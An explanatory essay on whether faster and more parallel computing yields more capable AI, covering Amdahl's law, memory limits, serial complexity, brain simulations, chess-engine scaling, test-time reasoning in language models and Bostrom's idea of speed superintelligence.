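Suppose a program takes an hour on one processor and 99 per cent of the work is parallel. The serial 1 per cent takes 36 seconds, however many processors there are. A hundred processors finish the rest in about another 36 seconds, which makes the program 50 times faster. A million processors finish it in under four milliseconds, but the program still takes 36 seconds, so the speed-up is only about 100, twice what a hundred processors achieve. A million processors could reach half of the ideal millionfold speed-up only if the serial part were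 no more than about a millionth of the work.

John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people who get a larger machine usually take on a larger problem instead of solving the old one faster. If they still run the machine for an hour, with 36 seconds of serial work and a million processors busy for the rest, one processor would need about 113 years to do the same work, which is a speed-up of about 990,000. Gustafson's formula is S = (1 − p) + pN, where p is now the parallel share of the time on the large machine.

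Both laws are correct, but Gustafson's result depends on the serial part staying the same size as the problem grows. His law applies well to training a larger model on more data, because each training step can handle many examples at once, while Amdahl's law applies better to getting one particular answer sooner. It is therefore easier to use a parallel machine to do more thinking than to speed up a single line of thought.

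Amdahl's law also measures a machine's speedup relative to one of its own processors, which is already far faster than a neuron. *Practical scalability assesment for parallel scientific numerical applications* (2016) notes that a faster processor speeds up both the serial and the parallel parts of a program to some degree. So the law limits how much speed a machine can gain from adding processors, but the machine still benefits from the speed of each one.

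The same paper describes a model in which processors also spend time communicating, and the total time they spend on this grows roughly with the number of pairs of processors. Suppose that 1 per cent of the work is serial and that communication starts out as 1 per cent of the serial work. The machine is then fastest with about 100 processors, at 34 times the speed of one. With 1,000 processors it would be only nine times as fast as one, and with 10,000 it would be no faster. Actual programs communicate more or less than this, but the example shows that adding processors can make a machine slower.

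### Memory, distance and waiting

A processor can only do arithmetic on numbers that have reached it, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which memory delivers them. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, as Rubin does at 16-bit precision, and its memory delivers 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes per second. To produce each word of a reply, a simple language model has to read all its weights from memory. Each 16-bit weight takes two bytes, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition. The memory can therefore supply enough data for only 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, which is 0.5% of the chip's peak.

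The usual remedy is to work on many replies at once. When the chip generates replies for 200 people, it can read each weight once and use it 200 times. This in principle lets the chip reach its peak speed, but nobody gets a reply any sooner.

Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises an essay by the company's vice-president Dan Fu, reports that training runs such as those for the language models DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often achieve only about 20 per cent of peak throughput. When companies run finished models, the figure is often below 10 per cent. Fu leads the company's work on making chips run AI programs more efficiently, so he has some stake in the figures being low. Both models are also now more than a year old.

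At 20 per cent of its peak, a Rubin chip would perform 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, slightly less than the 10<sup>15</sup> that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain. At 5 per cent, reaching 10<sup>15</sup> would take five chips. The share of peak speed used can therefore decide whether one chip is enough, but it matters much less than the uncertainty about the brain, since Carlsmith's mechanistic estimates alone vary by a factor of 10,000.

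Distance causes delays too. Light travels only about 15 centimetres during one cycle of a processor running at two billion cycles per second. If two chips are 100 metres apart in a data centre, a message and its reply take at least 670 nanoseconds, or more than 1,300 cycles. The brain's signals are slower, but they can arrive in less time than a neuron takes to respond. Its fastest fibres could carry a signal 15 centimetres in a little over a millisecond. The data centre is still much faster in absolute terms, but its processors may spend most of those 1,300 cycles waiting.

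Processors also often have to synchronise, so that all of them must finish one step before any can start the next. If each of 1,000 processors is late once in a thousand steps, at least one will be late in 63 per cent of the steps, and the others have to wait for it.

### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of AI chips

Fu's essay was a reply to Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon and the Allen Institute for AI who is known for methods of running models at low precision. Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argued that AI hardware is close to its physical limits. (He later wrote that an AI model had produced more than 95 per cent of the text, mostly from his spoken remarks.)

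Dettmers's argument starts from the difficulty of moving data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient, but they help less with fetching data from a distance. A processor's small, nearby memory is faster than its larger, more distant memory, even when both use the same technology. Memory already takes up almost all the area of a chip. Dettmers says that a company could easily build a chip with a peak of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, but that most of this speed would be useless because memory couldn't supply data fast enough.

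He also claims that GPUs stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018, apart from features that engineers can add only once. These include special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, faster memory, and arithmetic on 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. He expects improvements in how engineers connect chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027. In his view, each equal step of progress in AI takes a multiple of the resources of the one before, and better GPUs used to supply those extra resources, but now the only way to get them is to buy more GPUs. He concluded in December 2025 that only one or two years of scaling were left.

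Fu accepts that physical limits exist but thinks current systems are far from them, since they leave most of their peak throughput unused. He expects better software and training with 4-bit numbers to recover much of it. He also points out that companies trained the models of 2025 on older chips, so those models don't show what clusters of more than 100,000 new GPUs can do. Dettmers and Fu debated each other on *The MAD Podcast* in *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), where Dettmers again stressed the von Neumann bottleneck and Fu the unused performance.

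The low utilisation figures are compatible with both positions, because arithmetic units may be idle for physical reasons or because of poor software. Fu's gains are also limited. Raising utilisation from 20 to 100 per cent of peak would make training five times as fast, and Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic is about nine times as fast as its 16-bit arithmetic. Together these would make training about 44 times as fast, if memory keeps up and training works at such low precision. If each equal step of progress takes ten times as much computing, a 44-fold increase is enough for fewer than two steps.

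Dettmers overstates his case about GPUs. By NVIDIA's figures, Rubin has five times the 4-bit throughput of its predecessor. He could reply that this is another one-off gain, or that memory will waste much of it, and his deadline of 2026 or 2027 hasn't passed. But a limit on future chips wouldn't be enough to show that artificial general intelligence will never happen, as he claims. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for the brain is right, a handful of today's chips may already have enough throughput to match it, even at low utilisation. Dettmers also relies on a demanding definition of general intelligence that requires physical as well as mental work.

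### Steps that have to wait for one another

Some problems would be hard to divide even with perfect memory and instant communication. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku as an example. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard one, each square depends on the others.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes this distinction more precise. A problem is in the class P if a single processor can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. It is also in the class NC if a parallel machine can solve it in time that grows very slowly, no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the size. The number of processors must also grow no faster than a fixed power of the size.

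Addition is in NC. By adding in pairs, 500,000 processors can add a million numbers in 20 rounds, and with twice as many processors, two million numbers would take only one more round.

A pattern called Rule 110 seems hard to parallelise. It starts with a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight simple rules set each cell in the next row according to the same cell and its two neighbours in the current row. A million processors can update a million cells at once, but nobody knows a general way to find the thousandth row much faster than by working through the rows before it. If such a method existed, every problem in P would also be in NC. Most theorists believe some problems in P are outside NC, but nobody has proved it.

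Liu and colleagues define a problem as inherently serial if it is outside the class TC, which contains the same problems as NC. They suggest that predicting the motion of many interacting bodies, making a series of decisions and answering mathematical questions are inherently serial in general. Their "serial scaling hypothesis" is that more parallel computation will not be enough for AI to make progress on such problems.

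Most language models are transformers. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers and handles all the words at once within each layer, which suits parallel chips very well. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that this design limits one pass to solving problems in TC<sup>0</sup>, the class of problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Their proof assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the transformer grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

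A transformer with 100 layers runs them one after another, whether it reads ten words or ten thousand. If a problem needs more sequential steps as it gets longer, the transformer eventually runs out of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal think any model that can be trained on a massive scale will probably have a similar limit, because such training is only practical if the design is highly parallel.

A model can escape this limit by writing out its reasoning, a method called chain of thought. Each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a longer answer gives it more steps in a row. But each pass has to wait for the one before. A model that takes ten milliseconds per word needs 100 seconds to write 10,000 words, and giving it a thousand more chips may not help much.

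Running a network repeatedly doesn't always let it solve harder problems. Diffusion models, which make images by gradually removing noise, can take thousands of steps to produce one picture, but Liu and colleagues prove that if the underlying network is in TC<sup>0</sup>, the whole process is too.

The hypothesis is plausible but weaker than it may sound. The paper calls transformers "provably incapable" of solving inherently serial problems in general, but such problems exist within P only if P contains problems outside NC. The paper also acknowledges that parallel methods might handle most cases people care about or give accurate enough answers. For example, someone who only solves newspaper Sudoku may never meet a hard puzzle.

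The brain is also limited by steps that must happen in sequence. By the hundred-step rule, it has time for only about 100 neural steps in the half-second it takes to name a picture. A machine that took a microsecond for each dependent step could do 500,000 in that time. So serial depth is no reason to think a machine can't match the brain at quick tasks. It matters more for exceeding the brain, because on inherently serial problems a machine gains more from faster parts than from additional ones.

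Current AI hardware has mostly developed toward more parallel processing. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) calls training a strongly serial model nearly a worst case for today's chips, because the work comes in small pieces that wait for memory and for one another. Liu and colleagues recommend that engineers also work on processors with faster clocks and shorter delays.

### Simulations the size of a brain

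Neuroscientists have used some of the largest parallel machines to simulate networks of spiking neurons. The simulations usually run much slower than a real brain, even though the work looks ideal for parallel machines because every neuron can update at the same time.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Time for one simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | about 10<sup>15</sup> | 27 processors | 50 days |
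| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors | 40 minutes |
| Half of a human cortex, at reduced scale | 3.5 million | 42 billion | 768 processor cores | about 1.5 minutes |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes of Fugaku | 32 seconds |
| Parts of a macaque's cortex involved in vision, 2025 | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 32 GPUs | 15 seconds |

Eugene Izhikevich simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, but the simulation ran on his cluster more than four million times slower than real time. In 2013, Japanese and German researchers used Japan's K computer to simulate a network with about 2 per cent as many neurons as a human brain. One second of activity took 40 minutes to simulate, which is 2,400 times slower than real time.

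The half-cortex model comes from Pronold and colleagues, and EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* gives its size. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), simulating ten seconds of its activity takes about 200 core-hours, or roughly 16 minutes on 768 cores.

Fugaku, another Japanese supercomputer, ran the mouse simulation in 2025. The model divides each neuron's branching shape into many compartments and tracks the voltage and ion flow in each (Allen Institute, *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*). The simulation covered 86 connected regions of the cortex (University of Electro-Communications, 2025) and needed up to 32 seconds of computing for each second of brain activity (*Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*).

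The run also shows that useful speed can fall far below the advertised figure. GeekWire reported that Fugaku can perform more than 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. *CerebroSim* (2026) gives the simulation's estimated rate as 7.31 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, less than 2 per cent of that. If this rate and the 32 seconds describe the same run, Fugaku performed about 2.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOPs per neuron for each simulated second. That is close to the number needed to imitate a neuron with Beniaguev and colleagues' seven-layer network. At this level of detail, simulating 86 billion neurons in real time would take about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, even at perfect efficiency.

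When the neurons are simpler, communication is more of a problem than arithmetic. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, say that the main bottleneck in large simulations of this kind is sending spikes between the computers in a cluster. They ran the macaque model in the table. They also ran a larger network, with 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo.

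Results from Golosio and colleagues suggest that the German supercomputer JUPITER could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as the human cortex has. This was a projection, although Futurism described it as a demonstration that such a network could run on JUPITER. To estimate the needs of very large networks, Golosio and colleagues had four GPUs build their share of the connections without simulating any activity. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a network would fit in memory, but it doesn't show how fast the network would run.

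Other projects have already reached that scale. CerebroSim is a simulator for networks of 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer. The CerebroSim paper cites an earlier project, Digital Brain, which modelled 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. According to Golosio and colleagues, Digital Brain saves memory by not storing information about individual synapses.

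Neuromorphic machines, whose hardware imitates some features of the brain, can run much faster on small networks. Their standard test is a model of the circuit beneath about one square millimetre of cortex, with 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. According to *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026), one such machine, SpiNNaker, first ran the model 20 times slower than real time because its designers had planned for coarser time steps. Researchers later got it to run in real time by redistributing the work on the synapses. The neuroAIx system, which uses chips with reconfigurable circuits and special hardware for routing spikes, runs the model 20 times faster than real time.

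The test network has about a millionth as many neurons as a human brain, so neuroAIx's speed doesn't show that a brain-sized version would be fast. *Constructive community race* (2025) points out that the network is also too small to keep thousands of GPUs busy. Amdahl described this situation, in which the problem stays the same size while the machine grows.

None of the brain-scale simulations has shown anything like human intelligence. One reason is that nobody has measured the wiring of a whole human brain. In the large network on Leonardo, Golosio and colleagues chose the connections at random, so any neuron could connect to any other. Brains learn partly by forming and removing synapses, but Golosio and colleagues leave it to future work to add this to such networks when they run across many GPUs. The simulated mouse cortex on Fugaku was in a resting state and had no body to control.

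*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* describes two much smaller models with features that the large ones lack. A fruit-fly model with about 100,000 neurons follows the fly's measured wiring, and a worm model connects part of the nervous system to a simulated body and surroundings.

Markus Diesmann, one of Golosio's co-authors, told New Scientist that large networks can do "qualitatively different things than small ones". He may be right, but a large network with random connections is no more useful for thinking than an image classifier with random weights is for labelling pictures. Most of these simulations were run to test whether the software could handle a network of that size or to study how activity spreads. None was an attempt to build a mind, so their lack of intelligence is little evidence of what a brain-sized network could do with the right connections.

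McCarthy's slow-run test shows that the simulations' slowness doesn't explain their lack of intelligence either. A simulation with the right wiring, running as slowly as the one on the K computer, could still name a picture in 20 minutes. But speed would matter if the simulated brain had to learn its wiring from experience. At the rate of the mouse simulation, one year of experience would take 32 years to simulate.

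## What extra speed buys when the program stays the same

Soon after 1950, Turing devised a procedure for playing chess and worked through it by hand because the computers of the time could not run it. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that each move took him 15 to 30 minutes, while a computer of 2017 would need less than five milliseconds, which is at least 180,000 times faster. But the procedure looks only two moves ahead, so the computer would choose the same moves Turing did and play no better.

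The most direct test of the claim that speed limits intelligence is to run the same program on a faster machine. Many programs, such as the image classifier ResNet-152, just give the same answers sooner. Extra speed improves the answers only when the program can use more operations, for example to look further ahead or simulate something in finer detail.

### How far a millionfold speed-up goes

Suppose a chess program can look further ahead when it has more time. If there are b choices at each turn, looking d turns ahead means examining about b<sup>d</sup> positions. In chess b is about 35, so four turns take 1.5 million positions and eight take more than two trillion. A machine that is a million times faster can look further ahead in the same time by only

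log 1,000,000 / log 35 ≈ 3.9 turns.

A method called alpha-beta pruning can roughly double this. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level and starts to examine another. If it finds a reply that lets the opponent win its queen, it can reject the second move without looking at the opponent's other 34 replies. A program that always examined the best moves first would need only about b<sup>d/2</sup> positions, so a millionfold speed-up would let it look 7.8 turns further ahead. Real programs have to guess which moves are best, so they gain somewhat less.

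Modern chess programs, known as engines, also skip or cut short lines of play that look unpromising, at some risk of missing a good one. In *Doubling of time control*, a thread on a chess-programming forum, the user fastgm had the engine Komodo 9.3 play itself with different time limits. Each doubling of its time let it search about 1.8 turns deeper on average. At that rate, a million times more computing would add about 36 turns, although the engine would examine only a tiny fraction of the possible games to that depth. The depth an engine can reach at a given speed depends heavily on its program. According to *Useful data*, a page on the wiki of the engine Stockfish, Stockfish 10 needs to search about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a depth of 49.

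The table shows how a millionfold speed-up changes the largest problem a machine can finish in the time available, for problems whose difficulty grows at different rates.

| Task | Operations needed | Size before | Size after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up a list of n numbers | n | 100 | 100 million |
| Compare every pair of n items | n<sup>2</sup> | 100 | 100,000 |
| Update a grid n cells long, wide and high | n<sup>3</sup> | 100 | 10,000 |
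| Try every setting of n on-off switches | 2<sup>n</sup> | 100 | 120 |
| Look n turns ahead in chess without pruning | 35<sup>n</sup> | 100 | 104 |

The bottom two rows start from sizes far beyond any real computer, but the gains of 20 and 4 would be the same from any starting point.

A small gain can still be useful. Looking four turns further ahead in chess may reveal a trap that decides the game, so the only way to find out how much the extra turns help is to have the programs play.

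### Chess engines against themselves

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. The difference between two ratings predicts the score when the players meet, with a draw counting as half a win. If one player is D points stronger, their expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>).

An advantage of 100 points gives 64 per cent, and 400 points gives 91 per cent.

Several people have measured how much a chess engine gains from more computing alone. fastgm had Komodo play 3,000 games at each step against a copy of itself with half as much time. The blog post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* ran a similar test on Stockfish 8, starting near top-engine strength and halving its computing twelve times. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small neural network for two and a half days, then tested the finished network with different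 amounts of search.

| Engine | Increase in computing | Total gain | Gain per doubling at the start | Gain per doubling at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo 9.3 | 256 times | 766 | 144 | 51 |
| Stockfish 8 | 4,096 times | 1,399 | 335 | 14 |
| Braun's network | 1,000 times | 795 | about 141 | about 41 |

Braun's network had a rating of 1,658, that of a club player, when it chose moves without search. The same network reached 3,251, well above any human, with 100,000 searches per move, which took an estimated five seconds or less. In this narrow sense, speed alone can take a program past the best human players.

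Each doubling of computing power tends to add less than the one before. Stockfish 8 gained 899 points from the lowest four doublings and 97 from the highest four. The steps are noisy, and one doubling near the top gave 108 points while those on either side gave 35 and 67, but the overall decline is much larger than the noise.

Part of this decline comes from chess itself, because stronger engines draw more of their games and a draw doesn't show which engine is better. In the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair reported that the gain per doubling falls much less if draws are excluded. The decline might therefore be gentler in a game with no limit on how well one can play. But many tasks do have such a limit, because nobody can do better than a correct answer.

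In some games, more search makes an engine play worse. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, plays people online in games it starts without its queen, a rook or a knight. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that when the engine starts without a queen, its results improve up to about 800 positions per move and then get worse. The turning point is about 10,000 positions without a rook and 20,000 without a knight. With more search than that, the engine begins to play as it would in an ordinary game. This probably hurts its results because ordinary search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, and an engine without a queen needs its opponent to make mistakes. In the paper's test, a different search method raised the engine's share of wins from 35 to 58 per cent with the budget still at 800 positions.

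### Old programs on new computers

The same experiments can show how much more computing a worse program needs to match a better one. Stockfish 8 had an estimated rating of 2,977 when it examined about 136,500 positions per move. Kasparov's rating was about 2,860 when he lost in 1997 to Deep Blue, which examined more than 136,500 positions every millisecond. The comparison is rough because, according to Stockfish's FAQ, ratings from different groups of opponents are hard to compare, but such a large difference in positions examined is hard to explain unless Stockfish is the better program.

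The blog post *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Good home processors became only about eight times as fast over those years. That speed-up raised the old engine's rating by 189 points, which is 30 to 50 per cent of the gap between the two engines, depending on the rating list. These games all lasted 30 seconds or less. In another test, Rebel 6, one of the leading engines of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish on a modern machine.

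An old chess engine needs a larger multiple of a new engine's time to match it in a slower game. According to *Useful data*, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well when Stockfish 17 has about ten seconds for the game, but 16 times as long when Stockfish 17 has a minute. With equal time, Stockfish 14 is about 165 points behind in both cases, but each doubling of its time adds fewer points in the slower game.

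More search can also widen the gap between programs. In one of Braun's experiments, a small network trained to imitate a larger one was 176 points weaker when each used 25 searches per move, and 258 points weaker when each used 250. The small network runs faster, and when it got 58 searches to the larger one's 25, the gap shrank to 38 points. Speed made up for most of the difference in quality, but only because the larger network didn't get the same increase in speed. *Chessformer* (2026) instead improved the program by putting a new network of about the same size into Leela Chess Zero, which gained over 100 points with the same thinking time.

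Chess engines are unusually good at using extra time, so another kind of search is a useful comparison. A SAT solver looks for values of yes-or-no variables that make all of a set of logical conditions true. In the worst case, every known method takes exponentially longer as the number of variables grows. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) gave 200 such problems to old and new solvers on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem.

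| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| Maple (2019) | 77 | 195 |

Twenty years of progress in hardware helped Grasp solve three more problems and Maple 118 more. The extra speed did almost nothing for Grasp. But Maple was barely better than Grasp on the old computer, so its better methods also achieved almost nothing without the new one. This makes it hard to credit either hardware or software with a fixed share of the progress, because each made the other more valuable.

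The experiment isn't a pure test of speed, since the new computer also had 128 gigabytes of memory, while the old one had 1.5. The problems may also favour the newer solvers, because people have often used this set to tune solvers.

### Weather, proteins and oil

Thompson and colleagues compared many years of results in five fields with the computing power used to produce them. They found that each tenfold increase in computing power went with a roughly constant improvement.

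| Field | Improvement with ten times the computing | Share of variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts three days ahead | error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% | 22 |
| Predicting how proteins fold | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Finding oil (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

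Thompson and colleagues conclude that steady progress has required exponentially more computing, because each equal step of improvement multiplies the computing needed.

But programmers also improved their chess engines while computers got faster, so a calculation that includes only computing power counts some of the programmers' work as an effect of faster hardware. Thompson and colleagues attribute just 12 per cent of the variation in chess to everything other than computing power, whereas in the test with Stockfish 3 and 13, better programs accounted for at least half of eight years' progress. The problem is even clearer in protein folding, where two of the five data points are AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, which differ greatly in design as well as in computing.

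Thompson and colleagues defend their causal reading by pointing to experiments within each field. Before asking for a faster computer, for example, weather forecasters run the same calculation for twice as long to see whether the forecast improves. Deep Blue's team estimated in advance that each tenfold increase in speed would be worth 200 points, close to the 242 in the table. This is good evidence that computing power causes improvement, but it doesn't show how much of the long-term trend would have happened with the programs of the 1950s.

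The chess data suggest that much of the improvement in chess engines would not have come from faster hardware alone. An engine whose program stays the same gains less from each doubling of speed, yet engines as a group kept improving at a roughly steady rate while their computing power grew by a factor of 10<sup>8</sup>. A likely reason is that programmers kept rewriting them to make better use of the faster machines.

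In weather forecasting, a large increase in computing can bring much smaller gains in resolution and accuracy. Doubling a forecast's resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computing, so a millionfold increase would make the grid 100 times finer. The blocks of atmosphere in the American model that Thompson and colleagues describe would shrink from 13 kilometres wide to 130 metres. But at a third of a degree for each tenfold increase in computing, the error in a three-day forecast would fall by only two degrees. It had already fallen from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 by 2017.

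Small errors in the starting measurements grow as a weather forecast runs further ahead. Forecasters estimate the resulting uncertainty by running the same model many times from slightly different starting points, which can take 50 to 100 times as much computing. But they would need more weather stations, balloons or satellites to measure the starting conditions more accurately.

The oil figure is the least reliable of the five. Thompson and colleagues planned to study four companies but dropped three because the data were too sparse or looked wrong. The share of a company's wells that succeed also can't rise by 43 percentage points three times, because it would exceed 100 per cent.

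### Language models that reason for longer

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a language model can use extra speed for a longer chain of thought. Engineers measure the chain's length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes budget forcing, a simple way to control how long a model reasons. If the model goes over its limit, the software inserts a marker that ends the reasoning and makes the model answer. If the model ends its reasoning too early, the software removes the marker and adds the word "Wait", which usually leads the model to continue. The model's weights stay the same, so any change in the results comes from the extra computing.

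*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two models with 32 billion weights each, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Limited to 500 tokens, they solved 28 and 25 per cent of the problems respectively. Accuracy rose by less and less as the limit increased, peaked at 12,000 tokens, and then fell.

At two FLOPs per weight, each token takes about 6 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP. A budget of 500 tokens requires about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per problem, and a budget of 12,000 requires about 8 × 10<sup>14</sup>. If the chip's memory delivers 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes per second and each weight takes two bytes, the short answer takes 1.6 seconds and the long one 38 seconds. A machine a thousand times faster could produce the long answer in 38 milliseconds, but by this result, using the remaining time to extend a single chain of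 reasoning would not help.

The exact peak is uncertain because each of the 60 problems is worth 1.7 percentage points. Both models are also small by current standards, and a model trained to reason for longer may keep improving well past 12,000 tokens.

A much larger model also levels off, though much later. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) let Qwen3-235B use more and more tokens on search tasks and found no statistically reliable improvement beyond 112,000. Such a test can miss small gains, so the model may have kept improving slowly.

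The benefit depends on the task. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures. More reasoning helped when a question required several steps, but not when the model only had to recognize what was in the picture. On RealWorldQA, a test with photographs of everyday scenes, more reasoning did not improve the answers and sometimes made them worse. Someone who has misread a road sign won't correct the mistake by thinking longer without looking again, and the extra thinking gives them more chances to build on the mistake.

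### Many attempts at once

A parallel machine can also let a model try the same problem many times. This suits parallel hardware much better than one long chain of reasoning does, because the attempts don't depend on each other. With enough chips, 250 attempts take about as long as one.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults with tests that check each repair. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an older model long since surpassed, repaired 15.9 per cent of them in one attempt. With 250 attempts at each fault, it repaired 56 per cent at least once. That beat the best single-attempt result of the time, 43 per cent, but the model needed 250 times as much computing to repair three and a half times as many faults.

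If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

If p is 1 per cent, 250 attempts give a 92 per cent chance of at least one success, but if p is zero, more attempts don't help. In SWE-bench Lite, 44 per cent of the faults remained after 250 attempts. If every fault had given the model the same 15.9 per cent chance on each attempt, it would have repaired virtually all of them. The model therefore had little or no chance on many of the faults, and more speed would help with those very slowly or not at all.

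When a program makes many attempts at a problem, something has to identify the correct one. Tests do this for software, and a proof-checking program can do it for formal mathematics. Brown and colleagues found that in such fields, the extra correct attempts directly improve performance. Without a check, a common approach is to pick the most frequent answer. But suppose a model gives the right answer 10 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 30 per cent of the time. The right answer might be picked by luck after ten attempts, but after ten thousand the wrong one is practically certain to be picked, so the extra computing makes the final answer more likely to be wrong.

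### Which tasks turn speed into ability

One can use McCarthy's slow-run test to judge what a millionfold speed-up would add, by considering whether the program would do the task better in eleven and a half days than in a second. A program that searches for a proof it can check would do better, and so would a chess engine, though by less than one might expect. An image classifier would not, because it would finish almost immediately and could not use the remaining time.

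Speed matters in a different way when there is a deadline. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes two days to calculate, and a faster machine can make it useful without making it more accurate. Much of what people do also has deadlines, which is a good reason not to dismiss speed.

Tests can check the output in only one of Carlsmith's two examples of human work. A machine with an hour to solve a complex software problem could write thousands of versions and keep one that passes the tests, provided that the tests are good and the machine's program has some chance of writing a correct version. It could also write thousands of reviews of a paper for *Nature* within a week, but with no such test for reviews, it would have the same trouble as a brute-force conversation program in telling the good ones from the bad.

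## Whether a faster mind would be a more intelligent one

Most people would write a better review of a scientific paper in a month than in an hour. They could check the calculations, read the earlier work and come back the next morning to a paragraph they doubted. A person, unlike an image classifier, can therefore make use of extra time. Suppose that a machine already runs a program that thinks as a person does, and engineers then make the machine much faster.

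Bostrom would call this machine a speed superintelligence. The dispute is about whether speed could also lead to what he calls quality superintelligence, which is thinking that people cannot match in practice no matter how long they take.

### A year in half a minute

A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a mind running at a million times human speed would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds.

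| Human thinking time | At 10,000 times human speed | At a million times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.36 seconds | 3.6 milliseconds |
| 1 year | 53 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 40 years | 35 hours | 21 minutes |
| 1,000 years | 37 days | 8.8 hours |

Bostrom's simplest example is a brain emulation, a program that copies the workings of a human brain closely enough to behave as it does. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes him as saying that an emulation at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. If anything, that estimate is too low, because a person who works 2,000 hours a year would need 4,000 years to match eight hours of work at that speed.

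The outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. Bostrom imagines a mind running at 10,000 times human speed that watches a friend's dropped teacup fall for several hours. A one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, so it would seem to last closer to an hour and a quarter, which is still long enough to read a scientific paper.

A millionfold speed-up would be hard to build. If one step in the brain takes five milliseconds, the machine would have five nanoseconds for it, and light travels only 1.5 metres in that time. If the brain needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, the machine would need 10<sup>21</sup>, or about 3,500 racks of Rubin chips, and a signal could not cross that many racks within one step. At 10,000 times human speed, light could travel 150 metres in one step, and 35 racks would be enough. But even the estimate for this slower machine assumes that the chips run at their peak rate and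 pass messages without delay.

### What a fast human mind could do

At 10,000 times human speed, a mind given a week to review a paper would have the equivalent of about 190 years. It could learn the field from the beginning, check every calculation and write hundreds of drafts. A language model that writes thousands of reviews has trouble picking out the good ones, but an experienced reviewer can usually tell which of two drafts is better. A human-level mind would have the reviewer's judgement and could apply it to its own work.

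A faster mind would also have advantages over a large group of minds working together, which Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well, because it doesn't have to divide the task or spend time communicating. The one exception it gives is that people in a group know different things and approach problems differently, though a fast mind could also try different approaches one after another.

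Whether all this counts as greater intelligence depends partly on how intelligence is defined. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) assumes that speed and intelligence are independent, so a machine doesn't become more intelligent just by running faster. That is a legitimate way to use the word, but it doesn't determine what the machine could do. Someone who learned Chinese overnight and wrote a good physics thesis by the following evening would seem astonishingly intelligent, even if an ordinary person could do the same in ten years.

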